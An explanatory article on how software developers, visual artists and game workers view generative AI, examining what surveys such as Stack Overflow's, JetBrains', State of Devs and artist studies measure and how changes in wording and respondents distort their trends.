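# How Software Developers, Artists and AI Researchers Feel About AI, and What Changes Their Views

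## What counts as an attitude toward AI, and how it is measured

Generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or sound on request, spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It now does parts of many skilled jobs, and companies, trade bodies and academics have since asked people in those jobs what they think of it. The answers are loosely called attitudes toward AI, though the word "attitude" has a fairly settled meaning in psychology. Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken defined it as a tendency to evaluate a particular thing "with some degree of favor or disfavor". *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) starts from that definition and reviews 51 studies of questionnaires on attitudes toward AI, which measure rather different things.

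A practitioner community is a group of people who share an occupation that involves building AI, using it or competing with it. Software developers mostly use AI as a tool. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code write code to a developer's instructions, and some can also review it. Illustrators and other visual artists mostly compete with AI, since clients who once commissioned pictures can now generate them. Many artists also resent that companies trained image generators on huge collections of pictures from the web, including artists' work.

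Game workers fall somewhere between software developers and artists. A game studio employs programmers, artists, writers and voice actors, so the same AI system can help one employee and threaten another's job. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of the creative industries, lists routine voice work among the jobs under pressure. It also counts AI specialists at the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto VI* as displaced, because the company laid off its whole internal AI team in April 2026. That example is odd, since a company can close an AI team for reasons unrelated to AI replacing workers.

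AI researchers study and build AI systems. AI's progress helps their careers, which is usually not true for illustrators, but they also see the systems' failures firsthand, so it is hard to predict whether their opinions will lean positive or negative. The roles also overlap, since researchers use AI assistants to write code, as developers do, and a freelance developer can lose a contract to one.

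### Use, favourability, trust, threat and policy

Use is behaviour: whether a person works with AI tools, and how often. It is a limited guide to opinion. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) examines a large Danish software company whose management had defined levels of AI "maturity" and encouraged staff to move up them. An engineer at such a company may use AI every day because management is tracking it.

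Favourability is the share of respondents who say they feel positively about AI or AI tools. The result depends heavily on which of the two they are asked about, because a developer can be glad of a coding assistant and think that AI is bad for the world. Olpak treats this difference as a general source of confusion, since some questionnaires cover AI as a whole and others cover AI in nursing, defence or the classroom.

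For practitioners, trust in an AI tool means willingness to rely on what it produces. A programmer can like an assistant without trusting it, and still check every line. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how the American public perceives AI, defines trust differently. It bases its trust score on three statements: that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that AI will be safe to use. The second statement is close to a measure of favourability. Willingness to rely on AI's information and depend on its decisions goes into a separate score for "willingness to adopt". The study's trust figures therefore measure something different from those in a survey of developers.

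Perceived threat to one's work is a belief about consequences, and a person can hold it without feeling afraid. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat*, a study of university students, follows earlier work in treating threat as a judgement that AI may do harm, separate from the emotion of fear. Here again, answers depend a good deal on the wording. The *2024 Developer Survey* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, includes the question "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" A developer who feels safe until the next round of hiring, or a senior developer who fears only for juniors, should answer no, because the question covers only their current job.

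Policy preference is what a person wants governments to do, and it comes in at least two kinds. Safety regulation means rules on AI developers meant to prevent serious harm, such as required testing, incident reports, audits or liability. Protective regulation means rules that protect the income or rights of a group of workers, such as consent and payment for training data. A question about "more regulation of AI" would not distinguish an illustrator who strongly wants payment but has no opinion on audits from a researcher who worries about catastrophe.

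Researchers often add the answers to several questions together into one score. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American opinion, combines eight items into a "concerns about AI" score, including an AI robot that recommends cancer treatment, AI phone calls that trick people out of their credit card numbers, and AI that threatens the respondent's job. The score has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha normally falls between 0 and 1 and rises as people's answers to the items move together. The high value here means that people who worry about one item tend to worry about the others, which makes the score a decent measure of general worry. It doesn't show which worry a person has, since a translator afraid of losing work and a pensioner afraid of phone scams can get the same score.

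The problem is worse in shorter questionnaires. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* uses a scale with two items for "acceptance" and three for "fear", and these five items have to cover usefulness, trust and ethical concerns. Olpak finds scales that share a two-part structure but little content. One has a positive and a negative half, while another, from medicine, has one part on workforce impact and one on clinical benefits. So two studies may disagree about how a group feels only because they used different questionnaires. Olpak adds that one person can both approve of AI and worry about it, which a single scale running from "against" to "for" cannot record.

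Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' 47-country study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), names the three concepts separately in its title. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI, trust in the institutions that would control it, and perceived risk separately, then tests whether each predicts support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of it. This test requires separate measures. If the risk score included questions about regulation, a link between risk and support for regulation would be partly built in.

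### Losing the craft, losing standing

Two further ideas cut across the list, and a question about job threat tends to miss both of them.

Craft displacement is AI taking over the skilled part of a job, whether or not the job itself disappears. For example, a programmer may keep the same post, salary and title but now spend the day instructing an AI system and reviewing its code. An engineer whom Alami and colleagues interviewed described almost exactly this change. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) also raises the prospect of developers becoming testers of machine-written code, and *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) uses the phrase "different craft" for programming with AI. A programmer in this position can truthfully say that AI doesn't threaten their current job, even if they have lost the part of the work that made it worth doing.

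Status concern is worry that one's skill will earn less respect, recognition or standing. An illustrator who spent fifteen years learning to paint light has reason to feel it when friends ask which program made the picture, even with plenty of commissions. In practice, it overlaps with fear of losing one's job. A test manager in the Danish study avoided more advanced AI features at work because she thought testers were easier to fire than architects and a mistake would have worse consequences for her.

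Neither idea began with AI, and Alami and colleagues trace their subject to older research on machines at work. Harry Braverman argued that technologies introduced for efficiency took skill away from the people who had mastered the old craft. Shoshana Zuboff showed that when work was computerised, workers could experience the loss of hands-on skill as a crisis of competence, even where the computer let them do more. Stephen Barley observed radiology departments adopting the CT scanner and found that it changed expertise and status as well as tasks. Zuboff's result is especially relevant to AI tools because it means that people who can do more with a tool may still have lost something.

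### Who answers, and what they answer

Even a well-designed question gives a misleading figure if the wrong people answer it. The standard method is to draw a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. But nobody keeps a full list of the world's programmers or illustrators, so surveys of practitioners mostly rely on self-selected samples, made up of people who chose to answer an open invitation and who may differ from the community as a whole. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 developer survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) urged readers to share the survey "far and wide". Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the invitation.

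Organisers can partly correct for this by weighting, which means giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, weighted the 24,534 responses in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. It says some bias may remain because its own customers may have been more likely to respond. A large sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove this kind of bias.

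Comparing surveys over time is also difficult because organisers rewrite their questions. Up to 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers whether they used AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", with a list of kinds to tick. Someone who writes code by hand but drafts emails with a chatbot could have said no in 2025 and yes in 2026 without changing their habits. The trust question changed more. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) offers degrees of trust and distrust, while its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) offers conditions, such as trusting the output "when I can easily verify" it. A wary developer who ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could pick that answer in 2026 and be counted among those who trust AI.

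The most deceptive problem is the composition effect, in which a survey average changes because different people answer, even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 developers answer a survey, and 60 are favourable to AI tools and 40 unfavourable. A year later they all hold the same views, but 15 of the unfavourable developers are tired of the subject and skip the survey. The same 60 favourable developers are now 71% of the 85 who answer, so favourability appears to have risen by 11 points. If 15 of the favourable developers had dropped out instead, it would have appeared to fall to 53%.

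The general rule is short. If *p* is the true favourable share, and *a* and *b* are the fractions of favourable and unfavourable people who respond, then

measured share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

In the example, *p* is 0.6, *a* is 1 and *b* is 25/40, or 0.625. If *a* and *b* fall by the same proportion, the measured share doesn't change, so a low response rate distorts it only when one side loses interest faster than the other.

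The most direct remedy is a panel, a survey that returns to the same people. Of the 85 developers who answered both times, 60 were favourable in each year, so a panel would show no change, though its figure of 71% would still be too high. Weighting can leave most of the error in place. Suppose the original 100 were 50 freelancers, of whom 20 were favourable, and 50 employees, of whom 40 were, and that all 15 people who dropped out were freelancers. Among those who remain, 57% of freelancers (20 of 35) and 80% of employees are favourable. If the organisers weight freelancers back up to half of the sample, the overall figure is 69%. This removes only two points of an 11-point error, because the freelancers who left held different opinions from those who stayed.

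In election polls, a change in who answers can look like a change in opinion. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues compared ordinary polls from the 2012 US presidential campaign with panels, and found that campaign events changed who answered more than they changed how people meant to vote. According to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), a plain-language account of this work, fewer than 2% of respondents in one large panel changed their preference in the final month, and two-thirds of the apparent swings in the polls were phantom swings, caused by changes in who answered. Mystery Pollster's *Another 'Phantom Swing'?* (2019) cautions that such swings are very rare, and that there is little evidence that falling response rates have made polls less accurate. But that applies to professional pollsters, who work hard to prevent such errors. Surveys that recruit through an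 open invitation on a website are much less protected against them.

Survey organisers can also create a composition effect by changing who sees a question. Stack Overflow appears to have done this between 2024 and 2025, when people with no plans to use AI tools began to answer the favourability question.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on practitioners' attitudes, and they are good for different things.

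- Repeated surveys can show whether the average answer in an occupation moves over the years, provided that the wording and the mix of respondents hold still. Without a panel they cannot show that any individual changed their mind.
- A single survey gives a level at one date, and with a self-selected sample that level is shaky. Differences within the sample, say between senior and junior artists, are usually safer, so long as the invitation drew the same sort of person from both groups.
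- Forum posts are unprompted and carry a date, so they can show how a community's talk shifts in the days after a product launch or a lawsuit. They overcount people who post a lot. Researchers who have too many posts to read often use sentiment analysis, the automatic labelling of texts as positive, negative or neutral, and a gleeful post about a chatbot's blunder may well come out as positive.
- Interviews can show what people mean by their answers, and how enthusiasm and loss fit together in one person. Alami and colleagues spoke to 21 people at one company, which is plenty for describing an experience and far too few for estimating how common it is. They also caution that the links they draw between AI, its adoption and people's distress do not imply causal effects.
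- Statistical tests estimate whether one attitude goes with another after allowing for things like age, income or politics. They can show that people who feel threatened are likelier to support regulation. Whether the feeling produces the support is a harder matter, and an experiment that gives randomly chosen respondents different information settles more of it than a survey can.
- Records of policy outcomes, meaning what a government finally did with a proposal (passed it, vetoed it, weakened it or dropped it), let one compare what practitioners wanted with what they got. The cases are few and many other people lobby on each one, so a match between opinion and law is weak evidence of influence. A clear mismatch is more informative, since it rules out the idea that governments simply follow the experts.

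## Repeated surveys of software developers

Stack Overflow has surveyed people who write code every year since 2011, and in 2023 it began asking them about AI tools. Use rose steeply, favourability dropped in 2025 and recovered a little in 2026, and trust fell for a year, then nearly tripled. The rise in use is reliable, but the other changes depend heavily on which respondents saw each question and which answers they could choose.

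### A smaller and different crowd

Stack Overflow collected 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The next edition opened on 23 June 2026 and stayed open about twice as long, but Stack Overflow (2026) counted only 30,903 responses, 37% fewer.

The questionnaire also grew, from the 62 questions reported in the 2025 press release (Stack Overflow, 2025) to 103 in 2026. Many people stopped early or skipped parts. In 2026, 21,115 people gave the size of their employer, 18,876 said how happy they were at work, 14,428 gave their view of AI tools and 14,304 said how far they trusted them. The question about people's view of AI tools had 33,412 answers in 2025, so the 2026 figure is based on 57% fewer people.

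A sample of 14,428 is still large, but respondents who reached the AI questions may feel more strongly about AI than those who quit the survey earlier.

Stack Overflow also changed how it identifies professional developers. Through 2025, they were people who called themselves "a developer by profession". The 2026 survey dropped that question, so Our World in Data now counts people who "create code as a primary part of" their job. The new definition includes biologists who mainly write analysis scripts, who probably didn't fit the old one. It excludes engineering managers who no longer write code, though they fit the old one.

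Another result also suggests that the sample changed. The share of respondents working in an organisation of one rose from 4% to 10% in a year, while the share who called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed stayed about the same, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are helping people start companies alone. That is surely true of some people, but it is odd for one-person businesses to more than double without any rise in self-employment. A change in who answered the survey seems at least as likely an explanation.

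### Use

According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The question stayed the same, except that in 2025 people who said yes also chose how often they used the tools.

Published figures for 2025 differ because they cover different groups. In Stack Overflow (2025), 78.5% of all respondents and 80.8% of professional developers used AI tools. Including respondents who planned to start raises the share of all respondents to 84%, the figure most headlines used. Only 47% used the tools daily.

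Stack Overflow reworded the use question in 2026, so the best evidence for that year comes from other surveys. JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 developers in January and found that 90% regularly used AI at work. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a larger survey from May to July, in which 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents at least weekly and 68% used them daily. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over several steps, editing files and running code. Stack Overflow's own figures for agent use were 31% in 2025 and 59% in a small "pulse" survey in April 2026.

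JetBrains also asked developers how much of their previous month's code came from agents (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). On average, they attributed about 47% of their code entirely to agents, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves alone. These figures are rough and add up to 112% because developers chose ranges such as "21%–40%" and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Based on these answers, JetBrains classed about 31% of developers as "agentic coders", who had agents write 84% of their code on average, and 23% as "manual coders", who still wrote about three-quarters by hand. The remaining 47% mixed the two.

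JetBrains' full annual report, published on 27 November 2026, covers 28,945 developers, 96% of whom used at least one AI tool at work. These figures deserve some caution because they come from DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a Chinese news brief labelled as written by an AI model.

Large surveys can produce very different results even on factual questions. Stack Overflow found that 66% of developers who use coding agents used Claude Code and 59% used GitHub Copilot. In the same summer, JetBrains found 39% and 21% among professional developers. Stack Overflow's restriction to agent users explains very little of the gap, because nine in ten people in the JetBrains sample used agents every week. Stack Overflow's respondents may have selected every tool they had tried, or the two companies may reach different programmers. In either case, a gap of a few points between two surveys on how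 developers feel about AI is almost no evidence of a real difference.

Stack Overflow writes that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day in 2026, but the accompanying article describes the same breakdown as covering people who use AI daily. The 80% therefore appears to be a share of daily users rather than all respondents.

### Favourability

More than 70% of respondents were favourable to using AI tools in their work in 2023 and 2024. The share fell to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026. The answers for the last two years were as follows.

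| Answer | 2025 (33,412 people) | 2026 (14,428 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 22.9% | 31.6% |
| Favourable (2026: "somewhat favorable") | 36.8% | 30.4% |
| Indifferent (2026: "neutral") | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Unsure | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Unfavourable (2026: "somewhat unfavorable") | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 9.6% | 6.9% |

Some of the jump in "very favorable" may reflect growing enthusiasm, but Stack Overflow also weakened the option below it from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable". A developer who chose "favorable" in 2025 had no exact match in 2026 and may have moved up. The combined share of the two favourable answers is a safer comparison, and it rose by about two points. The combined unfavourable share rose by about one point, from 20.4% to 21.5%.

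The larger change came a year earlier, between 2024 and 2025, and is probably mostly an artefact of who was asked. The favourable share fell from 72.0% to 59.7%, and the unfavourable share rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. In 2024, 24% of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to, and if they had answered the favourability question, far more than 6.4% of the answers should have been unfavourable. Stack Overflow probably put the question only to people who used AI tools or planned to. In 2025, almost the same number of people answered it as answered the question about use, so they must have included people who neither used AI tools nor planned to.

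The published counts allow a rough correction. About 19,900 people were favourable in 2025, and about 28,200 respondents used AI tools or planned to. If nobody who rejected the tools was favourable to them, which must be close to true, then about 71% of those 28,200 were favourable, and nearly all of the 12-point fall disappears. If a tenth of the people who rejected the tools were favourable, the figure is 69%, still close to the 2024 level.

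The 2026 respondents may again have been mostly AI users. Only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered the trust question chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". A year earlier, more than a fifth of respondents had said they didn't use AI tools. Some of them will have started since, but surely not nearly all, so either Stack Overflow steered non-users away from the trust question or they skipped it. Almost the same number of people answered the favourability question, and they were presumably much the same people. If so, the 62% for 2026 describes AI users, and the comparable 2025 figure is somewhere near 70%. Favourability among users would then have fallen while the published figure rose.

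That reconstruction rests on guesses about who saw which question, but it makes sense. The first people to adopt a tool tend to like it, and later adopters may use it because a manager expects them to. Stack Overflow found that 71% of daily users were favourable in 2026, against 62% overall. If about 70% of those who answered were daily users, only around 40% of the rest were favourable.

A second survey asked a broader question and found less favorable views. *State of Devs 2026* (2026), an online survey of developers by Devographics, collected 5,463 responses between July and September 2026. It asked for people's overall opinion of AI on a nine-point scale from "100% negative" to "100% positive". The report's text gives 49% positive and 42% negative, but the published counts differ slightly and are a better guide because anyone can add them up. Of 4,866 answers, 2,422 were positive (49.8%),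 1,914 were negative (39.3%) and 530 were neutral (10.9%).

The report calls these views "heavily polarised", which is partly right. More respondents chose "negative" than "slightly negative", and more chose "positive" than "slightly positive". But only 9.5% chose either end of the scale (314 people chose "100% negative" and 150 chose "100% positive"), while 35% chose neutral or one of the "slightly" answers.

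About 39% of developers in this survey were negative about AI, while about 22% of those in Stack Overflow's survey were unfavourable to AI tools in their work. Part of that gap must come from the different samples, but its direction is what one would expect if some developers find a coding assistant useful and dislike much else about AI.

### Trust

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the 2026 answer options were conditions for trusting AI rather than degrees of trust, and the same answers can produce very different trust figures.

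| Answers counted as trust in 2026 | Share of 14,304 people |
|---|---|
| "Many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| Also "many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 22.9% |
| Also "when I can easily verify the output" | 71.0% |
| Also "low-risk work tasks only" | 87.2% |

The 87% counts everyone except the 12.3% who don't trust AI for most work tasks and the few who were unsure or didn't use it. By far the most common answer, at 48%, was trusting AI "when I can easily verify the output". It is doubtful whether this is trust, since someone who checks every line is relying on the check. If trust means willingness to rely on what a tool produces, 23% is probably the closest figure, though people who chose the verification answer may still rely on AI for many small things.

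Comparing the 23% with the 2025 figure and reporting a fall would be just as wrong. Stack Overflow could have made the two years' results comparable by asking a random half of respondents the old question and the rest the new one.

The 2025 figure has problems of its own, because at least four versions of it exist:

- The 33% figure is the share of all respondents who trusted AI's accuracy, either highly (3.1%) or somewhat (29.6%). Tech.co's *Survey* compares it with 43% in 2024.
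- Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40% in previous years. Both numbers sit three or four points below Tech.co's, and "highly trust" was worth about three points in 2025. The 29% is therefore most likely the "somewhat trust" answer alone, with the decimal cut off.
- Stack Overflow's chief executive gives "about 30 percent" in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, which could be a rounding of either figure.
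- The 31% in the 2026 report matches nothing obvious. Developers with more than ten years' experience come to 31.1%, but the report doesn't mention them. It may be a slip, since 31% was the share of respondents who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024.

If the last guess is right, the "huge increase" comes from comparing trust in 2026 with distrust in 2024, which would be a bad comparison even with the correct number.

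Stack Overflow's report is similarly inconsistent about complex tasks. Its text gives the share of professional developers who thought AI tools struggled with such tasks as 35% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. But in the table below the text, 29% is the share who rated the tools good or very good at complex tasks, while 41% rated them bad or very poor. Stack Overflow therefore appears to have described a fall in positive ratings as a fall in negative ones.

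Surveys by companies with something to sell can make the same opinion look more alarming. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, found that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI-generated code to work correctly. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had nearly the same result, with 97% of respondents choosing something other than "highly trust". Few programmers would fully trust a colleague's code either. Sonar's finding that only 48% always check AI-assisted code before adding it to a project is more troubling.

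Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). Using the tools may build trust, or people who trust them may use them more. A survey that each person answers only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

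Developers' trust in AI varies little with experience. In 2025, about 31% of those with more than ten years' experience trusted AI's accuracy, against 34% of those with one to five years. A year later, JetBrains found that senior developers were among the first to hand their coding to agents, with about a quarter of them generating more than 80% of their code that way. Developers who can spot bad answers quickly can delegate work to AI without trusting it much.

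### More use, steady liking, less happiness

In 2026, 18,876 people answered Stack Overflow's question on job satisfaction. Of these, 22% were happy at work, 33% were not happy and 45% were in between, which Stack Overflow labels "complacent". Stack Overflow reports fewer happy people and more unhappy ones than the year before. Job satisfaction depends on things like the boss, pay and the risk of redundancy, so it can be low even though the favourability figure for AI tools is 62%.

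In *State of Devs 2026*, a quarter of developers had been laid off at some point, and nearly one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months. About 26% thought it somewhat or very likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, while half thought it unlikely. Bad management was the most common workplace problem over a career, at 63%, followed by burnout at 62%. The burnout figure was the same as the year before, although AI use had grown a great deal. But a lifetime figure changes slowly, so AI could still be making burnout worse now.

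The same survey asked about recent states of mind. According to the report, around two-thirds of respondents had felt less motivated and more cynical, but those percentages cover only the 4,484 people who ticked at least one item on a list of complaints. The list seems to have had no "none of these" option, so contented developers would have left it blank. Of all 5,463 respondents, 54% reported feeling less motivated and 49% more cynical. The true figures are probably somewhere between the two versions, which is still high.

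The totals also don't show whether the unhappy developers are the ones who dislike AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 results, 38% of respondents were not favourable to AI tools and 33% were unhappy at work. Every unhappy developer could be in that 38%. Or a third of the developers who favour AI tools and a third of those who don't could be unhappy, in which case unhappiness at work would be unrelated to opinions of AI tools. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, so a researcher could check.

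AI could also make work worse for people who like the tools, for example by giving them more to check. In 2025, 66% of Stack Overflow's respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found that debugging AI-generated code took more time. By late 2026, according to DoNews, 58% of JetBrains' respondents had to do extra review of AI-generated code. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes machine-written changes piling up faster than teams can review them.

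Another possibility is that developers stop noticing the benefits. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, a maker of software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in one year, and only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. Coding tools improved quickly over that year, so they are unlikely to have become that much less useful. The hours saved on typing may have gone into reviewing. Developers may also now compare AI with last year's AI instead of with working by hand, or Atlassian may have reached different people.

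In JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers wanted to hand dull work to AI and stay in control of creative and complex work, and their worries included losing their sense of competence. A year later, agents were writing nearly half of the code. In DoNews' summary of the newest JetBrains report, 55% of developers say that AI makes them more creative and 46% feel less ownership of their code. Many developers could hold both views, since someone might enjoy building more things but take less pride in each one.

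Fear of replacement seems to have been a smaller concern, at least until recently. The share of respondents who did not see AI as a threat to their job fell only slightly during a year of rapid adoption, from 68% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools*.

### Which shifts survive the changes of method

The rise in AI use from 44% to 79% is very unlikely to come only from changes in who answered the survey. For that to be the case, non-users would have to have become almost five times less likely to respond, relative to users. People who dislike AI may well have stopped responding, but hardly on that scale. JetBrains also finds very high use with a different sample and its own weighting.

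The two-point rise in favourability between 2025 and 2026 is not good evidence that developers' views changed. The same rise would appear if nobody changed their mind but unfavourable developers became about 9% less likely than favourable ones to reach the question. That is plausible, because 57% fewer people answered and non-users were probably missing. In every year, a clear majority of those who answered liked the tools. Around a fifth do dislike them, and the low figure of 6.4% in 2024 probably reflects who saw the question.

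The fall in trust from 43% to 33% between 2024 and 2025 is harder to judge. *A look back before we look forward* says that the 2025 question added a neutral option, which would have drawn some people who would otherwise have chosen "somewhat trust". That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which 43% trusted AI's accuracy, 31% distrusted it, and about a quarter must have given some other answer. Who was asked matters more. If the 2024 question went only to people who used AI tools, the comparable 2025 figure could be as high as 41%, and most of the fall would disappear. Trust probably did fall, but by less than the headlines suggested. The reported jump to 87% in 2026 comes from the new answer options, and no published figure shows whether trust rose or fell that year.

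Job satisfaction lies somewhere in between. The decline covers a single year, in which the survey lost more than a third of its respondents and its share of one-person businesses more than doubled. *State of Devs* found plenty of low morale in a separate sample, but it first asked about recent state of mind in 2026, so it can't show whether morale is getting worse.

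## Surveys of visual artists and of the game industry

Surveys of visual artists are newer and more scattered than surveys of developers. Academics, trade associations and software companies have each surveyed their own samples since 2023, and the results range from mixed feelings to near-universal dislike. The game industry has a survey more like Stack Overflow's, in which the organisers of the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large annual trade event, ask people across the industry how generative AI is affecting it. The share who call the effect negative nearly tripled in two years, but the organisers changed the survey in the second year.

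### Artists in 2023

Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, surveyed artists between March and September 2023, about a year after image generators such as Midjourney reached the public. They first recruited 252 people through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont, emails to artists' groups and direct contact with professionals. The survey company Qualtrics then supplied 264 more within two weeks from its panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. Excluding incomplete responses left 459 artists.

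Of these, 62% agreed that AI models were a threat to art workers. On whether AI art models were "a positive development in the field of art", 45% agreed, 27% were neutral and 28% disagreed. Of all respondents, 22% agreed with both statements.

Lovato and colleagues also published counts for smaller groups, which cover 427 of the respondents. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with each statement.

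| Group | AI is a threat to art workers | AI art is a positive development | Companies should have to disclose training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had made art with AI (216) | 56% | 64% | 78% |
| Had not (211) | 69% | 27% | 83% |
| Professional artists (198) | 59% | 48% | 82% |
| Not professional (229) | 66% | 43% | 79% |

Artists who had used AI were more than twice as likely as those who hadn't to call it a positive development. They were only somewhat less likely to see it as a threat and almost as likely to want disclosure, so wanting disclosure doesn't depend much on disliking the technology. Professionals were slightly less worried than amateurs, which is surprising because they have an income to lose, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

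The sample included few of the people most directly threatened by image generators. Fewer than half of the respondents called themselves professional artists, and only nine were illustrators, compared with 167 painters and 116 photographers.

### Dislike and refusal two years later

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Anyone who had earned income from visual art could take part, including graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists, and three-quarters said art was their main living. Thirty-five respondents came through flyers at a convention for professional artists or through artists whom the first author trusted. The other 343 answered a call that artists in the first author's network had shared on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram,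 and had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link to the questionnaire. Respondents were not paid.

Of these artists, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, and 85% never used it in their work. Only about four people in the sample didn't dislike it, which is too few to show what sort of artist is more favourable to AI. The survey's detail on how artists avoid AI is more valuable.

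Avoiding AI takes some effort because ordinary software now includes it. One graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop and kept having to switch off new features. An illustrator had stopped using Adobe's programs, fearing the company would train AI on clients' work. Others chose their clients carefully, and a comics artist said many clients came partly because the artist didn't use AI. A few used chatbots for text tasks, such as transcribing meetings or suggesting marketing keywords, but kept AI out of their art.

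Some people who refuse to use AI have tried it. One illustrator used Midjourney and a similar program during their test phases, then stopped after learning that the makers had used artists' work without permission. Another tried to make still images and short animations but never got usable results. Both now count as non-users. Better software might persuade the second to try again, but it would not change the first one's mind.

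Artists who refuse to generate images with AI often still have to handle AI images. A 3D artist described clients sending them as a starting point, and 45% of respondents came across them in their practice every day. Refusal can also strain relations at work. An illustrator and animator wrote that the subject had caused tension with managers, and that both sides now tended to "dance around the topic".

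About a third of respondents said their clients or superiors encouraged them to use AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said neither. Those encouraged to use it tended to be employees, and one described it as "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". Those discouraged from using it were mostly freelancers, whose clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Some people who chose "neither" had clients with different policies, like an illustrator whose publishing clients banned AI while advertising clients were less strict.

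The 85% therefore reflects both artists' principles and the rules of their market. A scientific illustrator wrote that getting caught with AI art was "a death sentence" for an illustrator in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist them. Someone working under that rule would avoid AI whatever they thought of it. The pressure ran the other way at the Danish software company, where staff might use AI because management was counting.

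Most respondents also reported damage to their careers. Four in five felt they were competing with generative AI, 90% thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75% thought it had made their job or client base less secure. A smaller majority, 54%, said it had lowered their income, and 43% were neutral. The income figure is probably more reliable than the one for lost opportunities, because artists can check what they earned but must partly guess at the commissions they didn't get.

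While 61% felt negative about the future of their career, 17% felt positive. The optimists expected customers to keep valuing human work, thought AI's presence in their field would be temporary, or trusted themselves to adapt. An illustrator who also makes traditional prints said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

### Lost commissions

Trade associations have also asked their members whether they have lost work to AI. The Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 British illustrators in 2026. In *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports that 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, or about 44%, though Corrêa de Brito (2026) calls it 14% in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*.

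The respondents were self-selected. The Association of Illustrators' invitation to the survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, opens with a list of harms, including reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles. The association asked readers to pass the survey on to other illustrators, agents and educators, and explained that it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with government. It also asked to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but those who had lost money had more reason to spend ten minutes on a form that might help them.

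That bias affects the level more than the change if it was equally strong in both years, but it may not have been. According to 新京报, the association's report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. If the 32% comes from that survey, the association compared two samples of very different sizes, which it may have recruited in different ways. For the whole rise to have occurred without any new losses, illustrators who had lost work would need to have become about 1.8 times as likely to respond, relative to the others. That is a large shift, but it is conceivable for a survey advertised as a way to gather evidence for campaigning.

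If the survey question covers work lost at any time, as the press accounts suggest, the share can only go up among the same people, even in a year when losses slow down. In that case, a move from 32% to 46% would mean that about a fifth of the illustrators who had not lost work by 2025 lost some in the following year.

Of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest. A change in the share of these respondents between the two surveys could have affected the overall figure, but not by enough to explain the rise. Even if the 2025 sample had included nobody from a marginalised group, the 2026 rates would give 36% for that year, which is above the 32% reported.

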